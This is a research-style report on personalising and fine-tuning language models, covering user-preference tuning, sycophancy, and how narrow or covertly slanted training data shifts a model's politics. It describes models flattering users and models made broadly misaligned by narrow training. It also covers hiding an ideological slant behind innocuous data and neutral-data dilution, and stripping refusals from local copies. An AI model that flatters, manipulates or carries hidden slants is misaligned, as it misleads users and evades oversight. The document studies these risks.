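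These predictions are still far from reliable. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best-scoring model identified the reply that suited a particular user 75.94% of the time. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.3 between trained models' scores and human ratings of personalised replies. Even trained human raters agreed with each other only moderately, so the paper concludes that users should ideally judge their own personalised replies.

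### What personal tuning adds

Shenfeld and colleagues tested personalisation with 28 volunteers, who each saw 30 questions and chose between two replies to each. The program learned from the first 15 choices, and the researchers used the other 15 as a test. The volunteers didn't know about this split. In the test, one reply was GPT-4o's standard answer and the other was adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the adapted reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). But they never compared it with a reply adapted to the average volunteer, so some of the gain may have come from changes that nearly everybody likes.

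Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *PRISM-X*. They invited back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, and each talked to four anonymous versions of a model side by side. The generic version was Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it. The prompted version received a description of the participant, either basic demographic facts or a summary written by GPT-4o. For half of the participants, this version used a larger Llama model. They trained the pooled version on the combined PRISM ratings of all participants. The personal version used the same ratings and also learned ten short lists of numbers for each participant, which the software placed before that person's questions.

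| Version | Chosen after the first reply | Rating compared with generic (0–100 scale) | Average length of first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 characters |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 characters |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | 306 characters |
| Prompted profile | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 characters |

Pooled tuning accounted for about three quarters of the improvement in ratings, and tuning to the individual added only 1.46 points. In hypothetical bids for a weekly subscription, participants offered 43 cents more for the personal version, and 33 cents more for the pooled one, than for the generic version.

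Reply length explains part of this. Each extra 100 characters in the first reply raised a participant's odds of choosing it by 57%. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personal version kept a significant lead over the generic one, while the pooled version lost much of its lead. The prompted version did poorly largely because its replies were short. Kirk and colleagues also warn that they used small models and didn't optimise the prompts, so a written profile may work better with a stronger model.

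Other research is just as mixed. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) cites studies in which models without personalisation matched or beat personalised ones. Its mathematical analysis suggests this may be because personal tuning works well only if the people in the training data disagree in enough of the ways that affect which answer is best. If everyone prefers a clear answer to a vague one, pooled data is enough. The user who puts duty before career is a better candidate for personal tuning, because pooled ratings would average that preference with its opposite. However, PRISM-X didn't find a larger gain in conversations about values or controversies, so the benefit to such a user is plausible but unconfirmed.

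Results that rely on simulated users deserve less weight. Shenfeld and colleagues used AI models playing PRISM participants to judge replies to PRISM questions. They reported that replies written with participants' own instructions beat standard ones 61.9% of the time, and that their method won 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o also played each participant, and its overall ranking of the four versions was nearly the same as the humans'. But when it read a participant's actual conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

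### Flattery

People also reward a model for agreeing with them. An AI grader scored the conversations in PRISM-X from 1 to 10 on several traits. Taken together, the two tuned versions scored half a point higher than the others on flattery and 0.63 points higher on behaving like a friend. They also gave more specific answers, and specificity had the strongest link with high ratings. Flattery had the second strongest, with each extra point associated with a rating 2.25 points higher when length and the other traits were held constant. As a conversation went on, flattery from the model predicted more flattery from the user, and vice versa.

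The longer-term effects look worse than the ratings suggest. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and others, which found that flattering chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50% more often than other people did. The chatbots left users more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel, yet users trusted these chatbots more.

The owner of a local copy doesn't profit from longer conversations, as a company might. But an owner who trains the model on whichever replies felt good will probably still end up with a model that flatters them, and no outside safety team will notice. The user with the elderly father could guard against this by including training pairs in which the preferred reply points out something they have overlooked, such as a sister who already does most of the caring.

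### Communities, and how many people modify models

Groups with a shared language or profession have adapted downloadable models for years. Kirk and colleagues listed medical and legal versions of BERT, an older Google model that analyses text, among more than 140,000 models on Hugging Face in early 2023. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on the same site, quotes a user asking how to tune Llama 3.1 8B, a newer chat model, on a Korean dataset.

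Examples based on faith or politics are more mixed. The far-right platform Gab said in 2023 that it wanted to train a "Christian LLM", which shows demand but not that a model was finished. GPT-4chan, an open model tuned on posts from the message board 4chan, reproduced the board's abuse along with its politics. In a more constructive project, modular pluralism, researchers tuned small models on texts from different political and cultural communities. A larger model then summarises their answers, picks the most relevant one or combines their probabilities.

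Tuning may make more sense for a community than for one person. Members can pool their examples, and a group such as a Korean legal association differs from the average user in ways that are easy to name. PRISM-X compared individuals only with the whole pool of participants, so it doesn't show whether such a group would gain more.

The number of people who modify models themselves is hard to estimate. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that fine-tuned models received 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, models with continued training on large amounts of text received another 16%, and models that were only compressed to use less memory received 4%. One person's modified model can be downloaded a million times, so these figures are better evidence of how many people run other people's modifications than of how many make their own.

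*The ATOM Report* (2026) counts modified models using a label that names the parent model, so it misses those that lack the label or stay on private machines. *When Models Meet Users* reports that many developers want to fine-tune but find it technically difficult, and that the discussions concentrate on small models. Most people who want a model with a particular outlook will probably download one made by a stranger, which gives them some of the benefits of choice but requires them to trust that stranger. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns more generally that sophisticated personalisation may mainly benefit people with technical skills.

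### Isolation and exploitable profiles

A model that always starts from its owner's values may stop mentioning anyone else's. Kirk and colleagues feared in 2023 that personalised models would learn from people's earlier choices and offer more of the same, making people more like their past selves. Across a society, this could deepen political division. Their evidence came mostly from social media and recommendation systems, since few personalised chatbots existed at the time. Their warning is reasonable, but they didn't measure how a personal language model affects its owner's opinions.

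A single default can also narrow thinking. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT to generate ideas had ideas that were more alike than those of people who used a different creativity tool. Personal models could make people more varied as a group but expose each person to less disagreement. Another study in the same review found that people resist opposing views less when the views come from an AI, which they regard as less biased than a human. This could help owners of personal models consider the other side's case, but only if they choose to ask for it.

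*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) accepts that some AIs will take sides, but treats a number of widely used and trusted AIs that present several views as an essential public good. Under this sensible division of labour, someone could keep a religious model for family advice and consult a shared one before an election.

A personal model also contains a profile of its owner. In the mixture method, a few weights may reveal whether someone responds to warmth, authority or detail. An adapter trained on years of private letters could reveal much more. A fraudster or campaigner who copied it could test messages against it in private until one worked. Tailoring political arguments to a person has so far made them only slightly more persuasive, so theft of intimate details may be the more serious danger. Keeping the adapter at home reduces the risk, but uploading it to a public library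 brings the risk back.

Participants in PRISM-X found it more acceptable for a system to learn from preferences they state or ratings they give than to infer their preferences from things like chat history, psychological traits or bodily responses. On a 100-point scale of acceptability, the first kind of method averaged 74 and the second averaged 53. Someone who runs their own model locally can choose to use only the first kind.

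### Bounds on personalisation

Kirk and colleagues proposed in 2023 that users should be free to personalise models within limits set by society. Their framework has three tiers:

- **Tier One** bans responses that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence. The company that provides the model must enforce these bans.
- **Tier Two** contains rules that the model's provider, or a company that builds an application on it, may add. One example is a requirement to give several viewpoints when someone asks whether cannabis should be legal.
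- **Tier Three** belongs to the user, who can ask for any tone, style or values that the first two tiers allow.

A lower tier can't override a higher one. A user may have a rude or sarcastic model, but not one that helps make a bomb. On politics, the paper suggests that models might express different views within the limits of liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism. Even people who accept that limit may disagree about which views it excludes. The paper also leaves open which principles should be used to assign rules to each tier.

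The framework depends on a provider standing between the model and the user. A user with a local copy can take over every role and remove the refusals and filters that would enforce the first two tiers. Kirk and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty in 2023, writing that anyone with enough skill and computing power could use models like Meta's LLaMA to build and host a personalised system.

Others could still enforce bounds when a model or its output leaves the owner's machine. Hugging Face can remove a derivative model from its library, an app store can reject an application built on it, and a social network can delete the text it generates. Kirk and colleagues made a similar comparison to the hosting companies and app stores that already restrict online platforms. None of these could stop someone from talking at home to a model that reflects their prejudices. Monitoring those conversations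 would destroy the privacy that makes local models attractive, so owners will probably have to set the bounds on private use themselves.

### Several chatbots at once

Ghosh and colleagues propose an interface that shows several personas side by side, such as a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher, all answering the same question. One model can play all of them. They reason that a single polished answer leaves the user with nothing to compare, while competing answers require some thought and make it obvious that a question is contested.

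If the user asks about the job abroad, one persona might start from the father's needs, another from the user's career, and a third might ask whether the father has been consulted. On a local copy of the model, each persona could have its own adapter rather than only its own instruction. Four adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model, at the roughly 90 MB each calculated earlier, would add about 360 MB to a 16 GB file. Different communities could supply the adapters, with religious people providing the one for a religious persona.

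The number of personas matters, and so does how much they differ. Ghosh and colleagues point to role-playing games, which usually give a player three to five characters to follow. If the personas differ only in tone, the user gets the same opinion several times. This could be worse than hearing it once, because in an experiment on topics such as self-driving cars, a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did. A manipulator could therefore stage a debate in which every persona ends up on the same side. Users might also limit the debate themselves by choosing only personas whose disagreement they find comfortable, or they might soon learn to ignore the Skeptic.

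The proposal reviews existing research and sketches a design, but it does not test the interface on users. It calls for studies that follow people over time and compare the interface with an ordinary chatbot. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests asking supporters of each side whether an answer makes their case fairly. Using this check on the personas would catch a religious voice that religious people don't recognise as their own.

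## How narrow training material shifts a model's politics

Someone who trains an adapter on questions about family duty expects the model to give different advice about families. The model may also write differently about prisons or climate policy, although none of the examples mentioned those subjects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, call this ideological generalisation.

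Honest users may shift a model's politics without noticing. For example, an accountant who tunes a model on a firm's finance advice could unintentionally give it a political slant. Someone who wants a slanted model can use the same kind of training on purpose and then publish the examples, and even a suspicious reader would find no politics in them.

### The training sets

Graham and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that customers can fine-tune on OpenAI's servers. They wrote 200 technical economics questions and used a Claude model to answer each one from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. On what to tax, for example, the right-leaning answer was that taxes on capital discourage investment, while the left-leaning one focused on how much capital the rich own. All the answers were in dry academic prose and did not mention parties or politicians.

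The other sets were smaller:

- **Music:** 100 questions about musical taste, with answers that favoured either country music or pop, indie and hip-hop.
- **Food safety:** 100 questions with scientific answers, accurate answers in the tone of a wellness magazine, or pseudoscience.
- **Workplace:** 50 answers from a human-resources consultant who traced individual complaints to systemic causes.
- **Business finance:** 62 practical questions with right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers.

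Every set passed OpenAI's moderation check, including the pseudoscience.

The tuned models then answered questions in ten other areas, including criminal justice, health and relationships. GPT-4.1 graded the political lean of each answer from 0 (strongly right) to 1 (strongly left). For each question, the researchers calculated:

shift = mean lean after tuning − mean lean before tuning

The shifts are averages within each area. On criminal justice, GPT-4.1 scored 0.65 before tuning and about 0.33 after tuning on right-leaning economics material, a shift of −0.32.

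### Which topics moved

The researchers repeated the experiment on Gemma-3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, using LoRA adapters. The table shows the average shift across the ten areas. Negative numbers indicate a move to the right.

| Training set | GPT-4.1 | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Balanced economics | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.20 | +0.09 |
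| Country-music taste | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| Pop and hip-hop taste | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Workplace advice | +0.15 | +0.05 |

Each of the two slanted economics sets moved GPT-4.1 in the expected direction in all ten areas. They also affected its responses on everyday subjects such as shopping and work. The business-finance sets had about three quarters of the effect of the academic ones.

Training hardly changed the models' answers on some topics. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, shifted by only −0.02 after training on right-leaning economics and +0.05 after training on left-leaning economics. On a large set of American survey questions, the two economics models scored almost the same on race, automation, misinformation and trust in science, but differed widely on guns. Right-leaning training also made GPT-4.1 slightly more likely to choose "right" over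 "left" and "starboard" over "port" when asked about physical directions. It had no effect on the choice between east and west, so the shift probably came from a simple association between words.

Training on the balanced economics set moved Gemma-3's answers further right than training on the right-leaning set did. The same happened to GPT-4.1 on the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, which runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The original model scored −8.38, the right-leaning version −4.00 and the balanced version −3.50. GPT-4.1 starts well to the left, so training that makes it more even-handed also moves its score to the right. Some of the apparent conservatism may therefore be a move towards the centre.

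This can't explain the country-music model, which scored +3.38 on the economic axis and fell on the authoritarian side of the social axis. Its answers to a German voting-advice questionnaire were closest to the positions of the AfD, the rightmost party in the German parliament, whereas the original model's answers were closest to those of the Greens.

### Extreme answers

Graham and colleagues also wrote two sets of 85 questions meant to draw out extreme views. One covered subjects such as race science and antisemitism, and the other covered revolutionary violence and the denial of communist atrocities. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 (fully extreme).

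| Version of GPT-4.1 | Right-wing questions | Left-wing questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Country-music taste | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Pop and hip-hop taste | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Workplace advice | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Pseudoscientific food safety | 0.63 | 0.60 |

When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning economics model argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. A conversational version of the right-leaning model attributed most of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white people to genes, a claim the original model dismissed.

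On the right-wing questions, the model trained on the balanced set scored as high as the one trained on the right-leaning set, which again suggests that right-leaning content alone doesn't explain the shift. When the researchers reran those questions with five answers each, the original model scored 0.14, the one trained on balanced economics 0.29 and the one trained on right-leaning economics 0.40. More than half of the increase therefore appeared without right-leaning content. One possible reason is that an academic tone makes a model more willing to discuss a racist premise as if it were a research question.

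Tone mattered in the food-safety experiment too. The researchers tested the models on 40 messages from users with dangerous beliefs or plans, such as stopping insulin. The original model scored 0.74 for pushing back, where 1 is a firm correction. After training on accurate advice in a wellness-magazine tone, it scored 0.58, and after training on pseudoscience, it scored 0.10. However, the wellness-tone model sounded more credulous on neutral questions about hobbies, so the training seems to have changed its whole manner, not only its beliefs about health.

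### Training compared with prompting

To find out how much of the effect required training, Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt, with an instruction to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated the test with five random selections of examples.

On new economics questions, prompting shifted the model nearly as much as training did (−0.21 against −0.26 for the right-leaning set). In the ten other areas, right-leaning examples in the prompt produced almost no average shift, while training on the full set produced a shift of about −0.20. The left-leaning figures were closer, at about +0.15 for prompting and +0.20 for training.

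The researchers suggest using prompts as an easy way to preview what training will do. This seems to work better for leftward shifts. On criminal justice, the right-leaning examples moved the prompted model 0.11 to the left and the trained model 0.31 to the right. The comparison also favours training, because the prompt contained five examples, while training used 200 examples four times each.

### Mixing in neutral data

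Graham and colleagues tested whether ordinary material limits the spread by combining each set of 200 economics answers with 200 answers about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. With this mix, the right-leaning version of GPT-4.1 had an average shift of only −0.02, and its answers still moved significantly only on the environment and science. The left-leaning version kept about half of its shift, at +0.10, and still moved in all ten areas. The researchers think dilution weakened the rightward shift more because it runs against GPT-4.1's existing lean.

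Neutral data is therefore worth adding but doesn't guarantee a neutral model. It can also help someone hide a slant, because it removes most traces of narrow training from the activations. The researchers tested only this one-to-one mixture, so a larger share of neutral data might work better.

### Deliberate ideological tuning

People who want a slanted model can also train it directly on political text. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used about 6,000 political questions, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. They tuned four open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on one topic at a time, such as race or immigration. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each of these models' answers −1 for left or +1 for right, and they averaged the labels to measure each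 model's stance. Training on one topic also changed the models' stance on others.

In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tuned Phi-2, Mistral and Llama-3 to five political positions, from progressive left to conservative right. Their sources included 250,760 statements by 447 American politicians, whom they placed on the spectrum by the bills each had sponsored. Training first moved a model broadly left or right and then towards its exact position. They tested the models by having them rank political statements, take political tests and vote on bills from Congress. Tuning made the models much better at representing each position, and naming the ideology in the prompt added little.

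A very small model can be tuned in the same way. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) made liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 1B. They collected open-ended answers to 105 prompts on social and economic issues and counted refusals separately from agreement and disagreement.

These experiments used different models and scales, so their results can't show whether direct political training produces a stronger slant than training on 100 answers about music. But the political material is easier for a reader to recognise.

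### Why one subject affects others

The leading explanation is that the model infers what kind of person would have written the examples. A language model learns from human text that tastes, tones and opinions go together. Suppose conservative writers are twice as likely as liberal ones to prefer country music. If the model starts with even odds, one answer preferring country music makes a conservative author twice as likely as a liberal one, and ten independent, equally strong hints make the odds 1,024 to 1. Real answers aren't independent, and training doesn't calculate these odds explicitly. But the example shows that many weak hints about the author can add up to a strong one, which then affects the model's answers on political topics such as prisons.

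Much of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful material makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original experiment by Betley and others. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, a model praised dictators and recommended crimes. Most of this behaviour disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the implied intention of the code's author seems to have made the difference.

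Nadaf looked for this author inside Qwen2.5 14B, an open-weight model. The model processed the same replies twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Before any harmful training, the differences in activations between the two runs pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. Removing those directions throughout training on bad advice cut the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the identified directions to the model without training it on bad advice raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

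This is good evidence that such a persona can spread behaviour between subjects, but it comes from only one model. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being taught. In Nadaf's own code experiment, the version trained on security-course material gave at least as many misaligned answers as the version trained on plain insecure code.

Researchers have found internal features linked to politics as well. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, used a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B that separates tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress. Tam compared the released assistant with the base model, the version before Meta trained it to follow instructions. The base model completed the phrase "Medicare for All would" with a prediction of disaster for the American people, while the assistant completed it with a neutral description.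 Assistant training shrank the range of partisan scores more than fourfold, but researchers could still use the direction to produce partisan text. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) breaks such a direction into features that resemble political talking points.

Tam concludes that assistant training disconnects partisan knowledge from the model's answers without erasing it. Narrow fine-tuning might reconnect the two, which would explain why so few examples are enough to shift a model's politics, but Tam didn't test this. In Zhang and colleagues' models, about 4% of the units they examined responded to political training on all six topics. Freezing these units reduced the spread between topics by only 20% on average, so the units are at most part of the cause.

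The form of the examples may matter as much as their subject. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but AI-written questions and answers based on those documents did. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on liberal or conservative conversations affected a separate test of gender bias, though the shift was weaker on questions further from politics. Training on documents that stated facts about subjects such as factory farming changed only closely related answers. Human-written questions and answers can also shift a model. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on question-and-answer pages from think tanks and found shifts of −0.07 and +0.11, although that material was openly political.

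The person a model infers from narrow training material is not always a recognisable partisan. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5 32B to favour teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states, with about 100 examples each. Terry expected the first to become conservative and the second liberal, but their political answers shifted in much the same way, with both showing more support for gun rights and for abortion. The models may have learned to express opinions, or become less coherent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful tuning can damage a model's ability to play distinct characters, as well as change which character it plays.

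### Test answers and ordinary use

In the main study, GPT-4.1 graded the answers of its own tuned versions, which could have introduced errors. Three other models regraded the economics answers and agreed closely on which areas had moved, but less closely on how far they had moved. For right-leaning economics, their grades gave average shifts ranging from −0.14 to −0.21. All the graders were language models, so they may make the same mistakes.

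Another problem is that the grading instructions count systemic explanations as left-leaning. The workplace examples taught the model to give such explanations, so part of its leftward shift may reflect that it learned to talk like a consultant.

Forced-choice tests don't need a grader, but they have their own flaws. Graham and colleagues also asked models to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and initially always listed the right-leaning one first. Training on right-leaning economics had made GPT-4.1 more likely to choose whichever answer came first. When the researchers used both orders, the measured shift shrank from −0.38 to −0.27. Forced choices can also create an apparent lean, as Tam argues, because the model can't say that both sides have a point. When Wachter and colleagues let models decline to answer, the unmodified ones often avoided taking a side.

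The most alarming answers came from leading questions, which few people will ask a finance assistant. Its users are more likely to see a mild slant in ordinary advice. When the researchers rewrote the right-leaning economics training answers in the conversational tone of a typical chatbot, the average shift on GPT-4.1 shrank from −0.20 to −0.13. The shift on shopping questions shrank from −0.18 to −0.06, and answers about social norms and daily life no longer shifted significantly.

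The study's confidence intervals reflect variation between questions, not between training runs, so a second model trained on the same examples might shift by a different amount. Someone modifying a model can't rely on the published averages and would need to compare the model's answers before and after training, using questions its users are likely to ask.

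## Political slants carried inside downloaded models

Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model starts with whatever slant it already has. An organisation that wanted to sway many people could therefore publish a free model and let other companies build products on it, without ever dealing with the people who read the answers. The Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how widely a free model can be reused. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues, reports that developers used Qwen as the base for 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025. In October and November 2025, they built more than 2,800 models on one small version alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including a Brazilian legal research platform and a chatbot for Ugandan languages. Chinese developers tend to choose licences that don't require anyone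 to name the original model, so people who use the Ugandan chatbot may never learn that it was built on Qwen.

A downloaded model can acquire a political slant from the text it learned from, the developer's later training, or someone who alters the file and uploads it again. The model's answers may look the same in each case, so proof that the slant was intended has to come from elsewhere, such as a regulation or an admission by the person responsible.

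### What the training data contain

Many developers, especially outside the largest companies, train on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive includes articles from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of items. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that the archive held 37 English-language articles from the network in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

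An archived article may not reach a model, because developers filter the archive first. DFRLab therefore gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the openings of articles and checked whether it could complete them. This test couldn't show whether Pravda's articles generally reach models, since the model's knowledge ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. The model did complete, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model also completed a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. But it reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

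A model's ability to complete an article is good evidence that it saw the article in training, but not of how it would answer a reader's question about Ukraine. DFRLab's test therefore doesn't establish its prediction that Pravda text will "almost certainly skew" future answers. DFRLab also considers the Pravda network almost certainly designed to influence language models. If that is right, the people who run the websites intended this influence, and Meta merely failed to keep similar material out of its training data.

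There is stronger evidence that state media can change a model's answers. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched an open training dataset for text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. A government can therefore supply much of a model's training text about itself even when its text is a tiny part of the whole dataset.

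The researchers then trained an older open-weight model, Llama 2 13B, on more of this text. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to Chinese-language questions about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

The researchers also compared commercial models' answers about 37 countries in English and in each country's main language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language favoured the government more. The comparison can't prove the cause, but the researchers suspect ordinary training on the available text, not direct manipulation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*. One of them, Brandon Stewart, told Princeton SPIA (2026), the university's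 public affairs school, that states sometimes influence models unintentionally. A newspaper that a ministry controls to manage opinion at home can slant a foreign model even if nobody in the ministry has thought about AI.

Smaller languages are more exposed to state media. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that state media supplied only 0.19% of pages in a 2025 English web crawl, but 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. Well over half of the state media pages in those two languages came from outlets under government editorial control. In English, such outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, though the last part of this rise came mainly from independent publishers blocking web crawlers. Li and colleagues applied a 2025 classification to every year, and it counts the US government's Voice of America as controlled,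 along with Russian and Chinese outlets.

Developers can remove propaganda before training. Tilde, a Latvian company, did this for TildeOpen, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) explain in *TildeOpen LLM* that they first blocked websites linked to propaganda. They still found anti-Ukrainian and strongly anti-Western material in the Russian data, so they grouped those documents into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. In total, this removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

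This filter removed text by subject rather than viewpoint, so it probably also deleted independent Russian reporting on the war. The team's benchmarks for the base model tested grammar, reading and general knowledge, so they do not show whether the filter improved the model's political answers. Tilde deleted the text deliberately but disclosed that it had done so, and anyone who builds on the model can take this into account.

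Propaganda can also reach a model's answers through web search, without entering the weights. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Both models repeated the sites' contested or false claims in about 70% of answers, although Claude flagged or contradicted them much more often than Mistral did. Whoever runs the search tool can block a website the same day, whereas a developer who finds propaganda in the training data has to retrain the model or try to remove the effect by fine-tuning.

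### What developers train in

Chinese rules provide the clearest evidence that a government intends to shape models' answers. Colville and colleagues report that a company must register a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public there. The company submits its test questions and at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that trigger an incomplete answer. Rules from 2023 forbid content that harms the state's image, in both training data and answers. A standards committee under the regulator later published sample test questions. The committee lists one of them, on how to use social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan, under separatism.

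These rules prove an intent to control what people in China read, but not that Alibaba or Moonshot wants to change minds in Brazil, since a company may train one model for its home market and release the same weights everywhere. Colville and colleagues also quote Chinese officials and scholars who hope AI will spread China's account of itself abroad. Those quotes are evidence of an ambition, but they don't show that any particular developer was ordered to pursue it.

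DeepSeek built its R1 model from the same base as its earlier V3. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that V3 gave complete answers to sensitive questions in Chinese 52% of the time, and R1 only 30%. An updated R1 gave more stock replies that read like official statements. Because the models share a base, the web text they both learned from is unlikely to explain the change, which suggests that it came from DeepSeek's later training.

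In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models and found that they echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models in the comparison. The rates were low, however. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, against 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, so the scores aren't comparable. That model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI is an interested party, as its announcement about DeepSeek quoted the commerce secretary declaring that "American AI dominates". Its May 2026 report on the newer DeepSeek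 V4 Pro covered only capability and cost.

The German AI company Aleph Alpha also found a slant when it tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics in September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the models gave balanced answers 17% to 41% of the time and otherwise repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. These figures look much worse than CAISI's partly because Aleph Alpha counted every answer that wasn't balanced, while CAISI counted agreement with particular claims.

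The broadest recent comparison is *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), written for the testing company Vals AI. Ozerov put hundreds of questions about China to Chinese, American and other models. Some Chinese models openly criticised their government. GLM-5.3 Flash, for instance, answered a question about human rights violations with "Yes" and a list of documented areas of abuse. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and were more likely to endorse the official position, which a developer who checks only for refusals would miss.

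Testing in English would also miss some of the slant. Chinese models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, and generally less favourable when an instruction placed them at an American company. An American firm that tests a Chinese model in English, with instructions that identify the firm, is therefore likely to see the model's least favourable answers about China.

American models have slants as well. Most of those Ozerov tested became more favourable to China in simplified Chinese, though by much less than the Chinese models. OpenAI's newest image model sometimes added official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI has no obvious reason to want this, so the terms more likely came from the model's training text. Ozerov's scale also reflects a particular viewpoint, because it counts praise of the Chinese government "from a Western liberal-democratic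 perspective".

On domestic politics, Western models tend to lean left, as Gurgurov and colleagues found with the Political Compass Test. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it acknowledged that leading models had historically leaned left, blamed the kinds of text available online, and said it had trained the new model to be more balanced. Meta has an interest in this explanation, but it fits what Waight and colleagues found about training text. Meta's change to Llama 4 was deliberate, whichever direction it moved the model.

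### The language of the question

A model tuned for one country can be the least resistant to disinformation from that country's opponents. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with three models that others had built from it: Lapa and MamayLM for Ukraine, and Saiga for Russian speakers. They asked each model about ten wartime subjects in English, Ukrainian and Russian. For each subject, the model divided 100% between an accurate position and a Russian disinformation claim.

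The table gives the average share for the accurate position when the researchers asked in Russian for a careful historical analysis.

| Model | Tuned for | Share for the accurate position |
|---|---|---|
| Lapa | Ukraine | 50.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Not tuned for a country | 70% |
| MamayLM | Ukraine | 77.5% |
| Saiga | Russian speakers | 78% |

Lapa also scored below the four models' average in English and Ukrainian, by about 10 and 12 points, but the gap was larger in Russian, at more than 18 points. On the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime, Lapa gave the accurate position 30% and Saiga gave it 95%. Both answers listed much the same facts about Ukrainian elections and far-right parties, but Saiga's labelled the Russian arguments as propaganda, while Lapa's treated them as respectable history.

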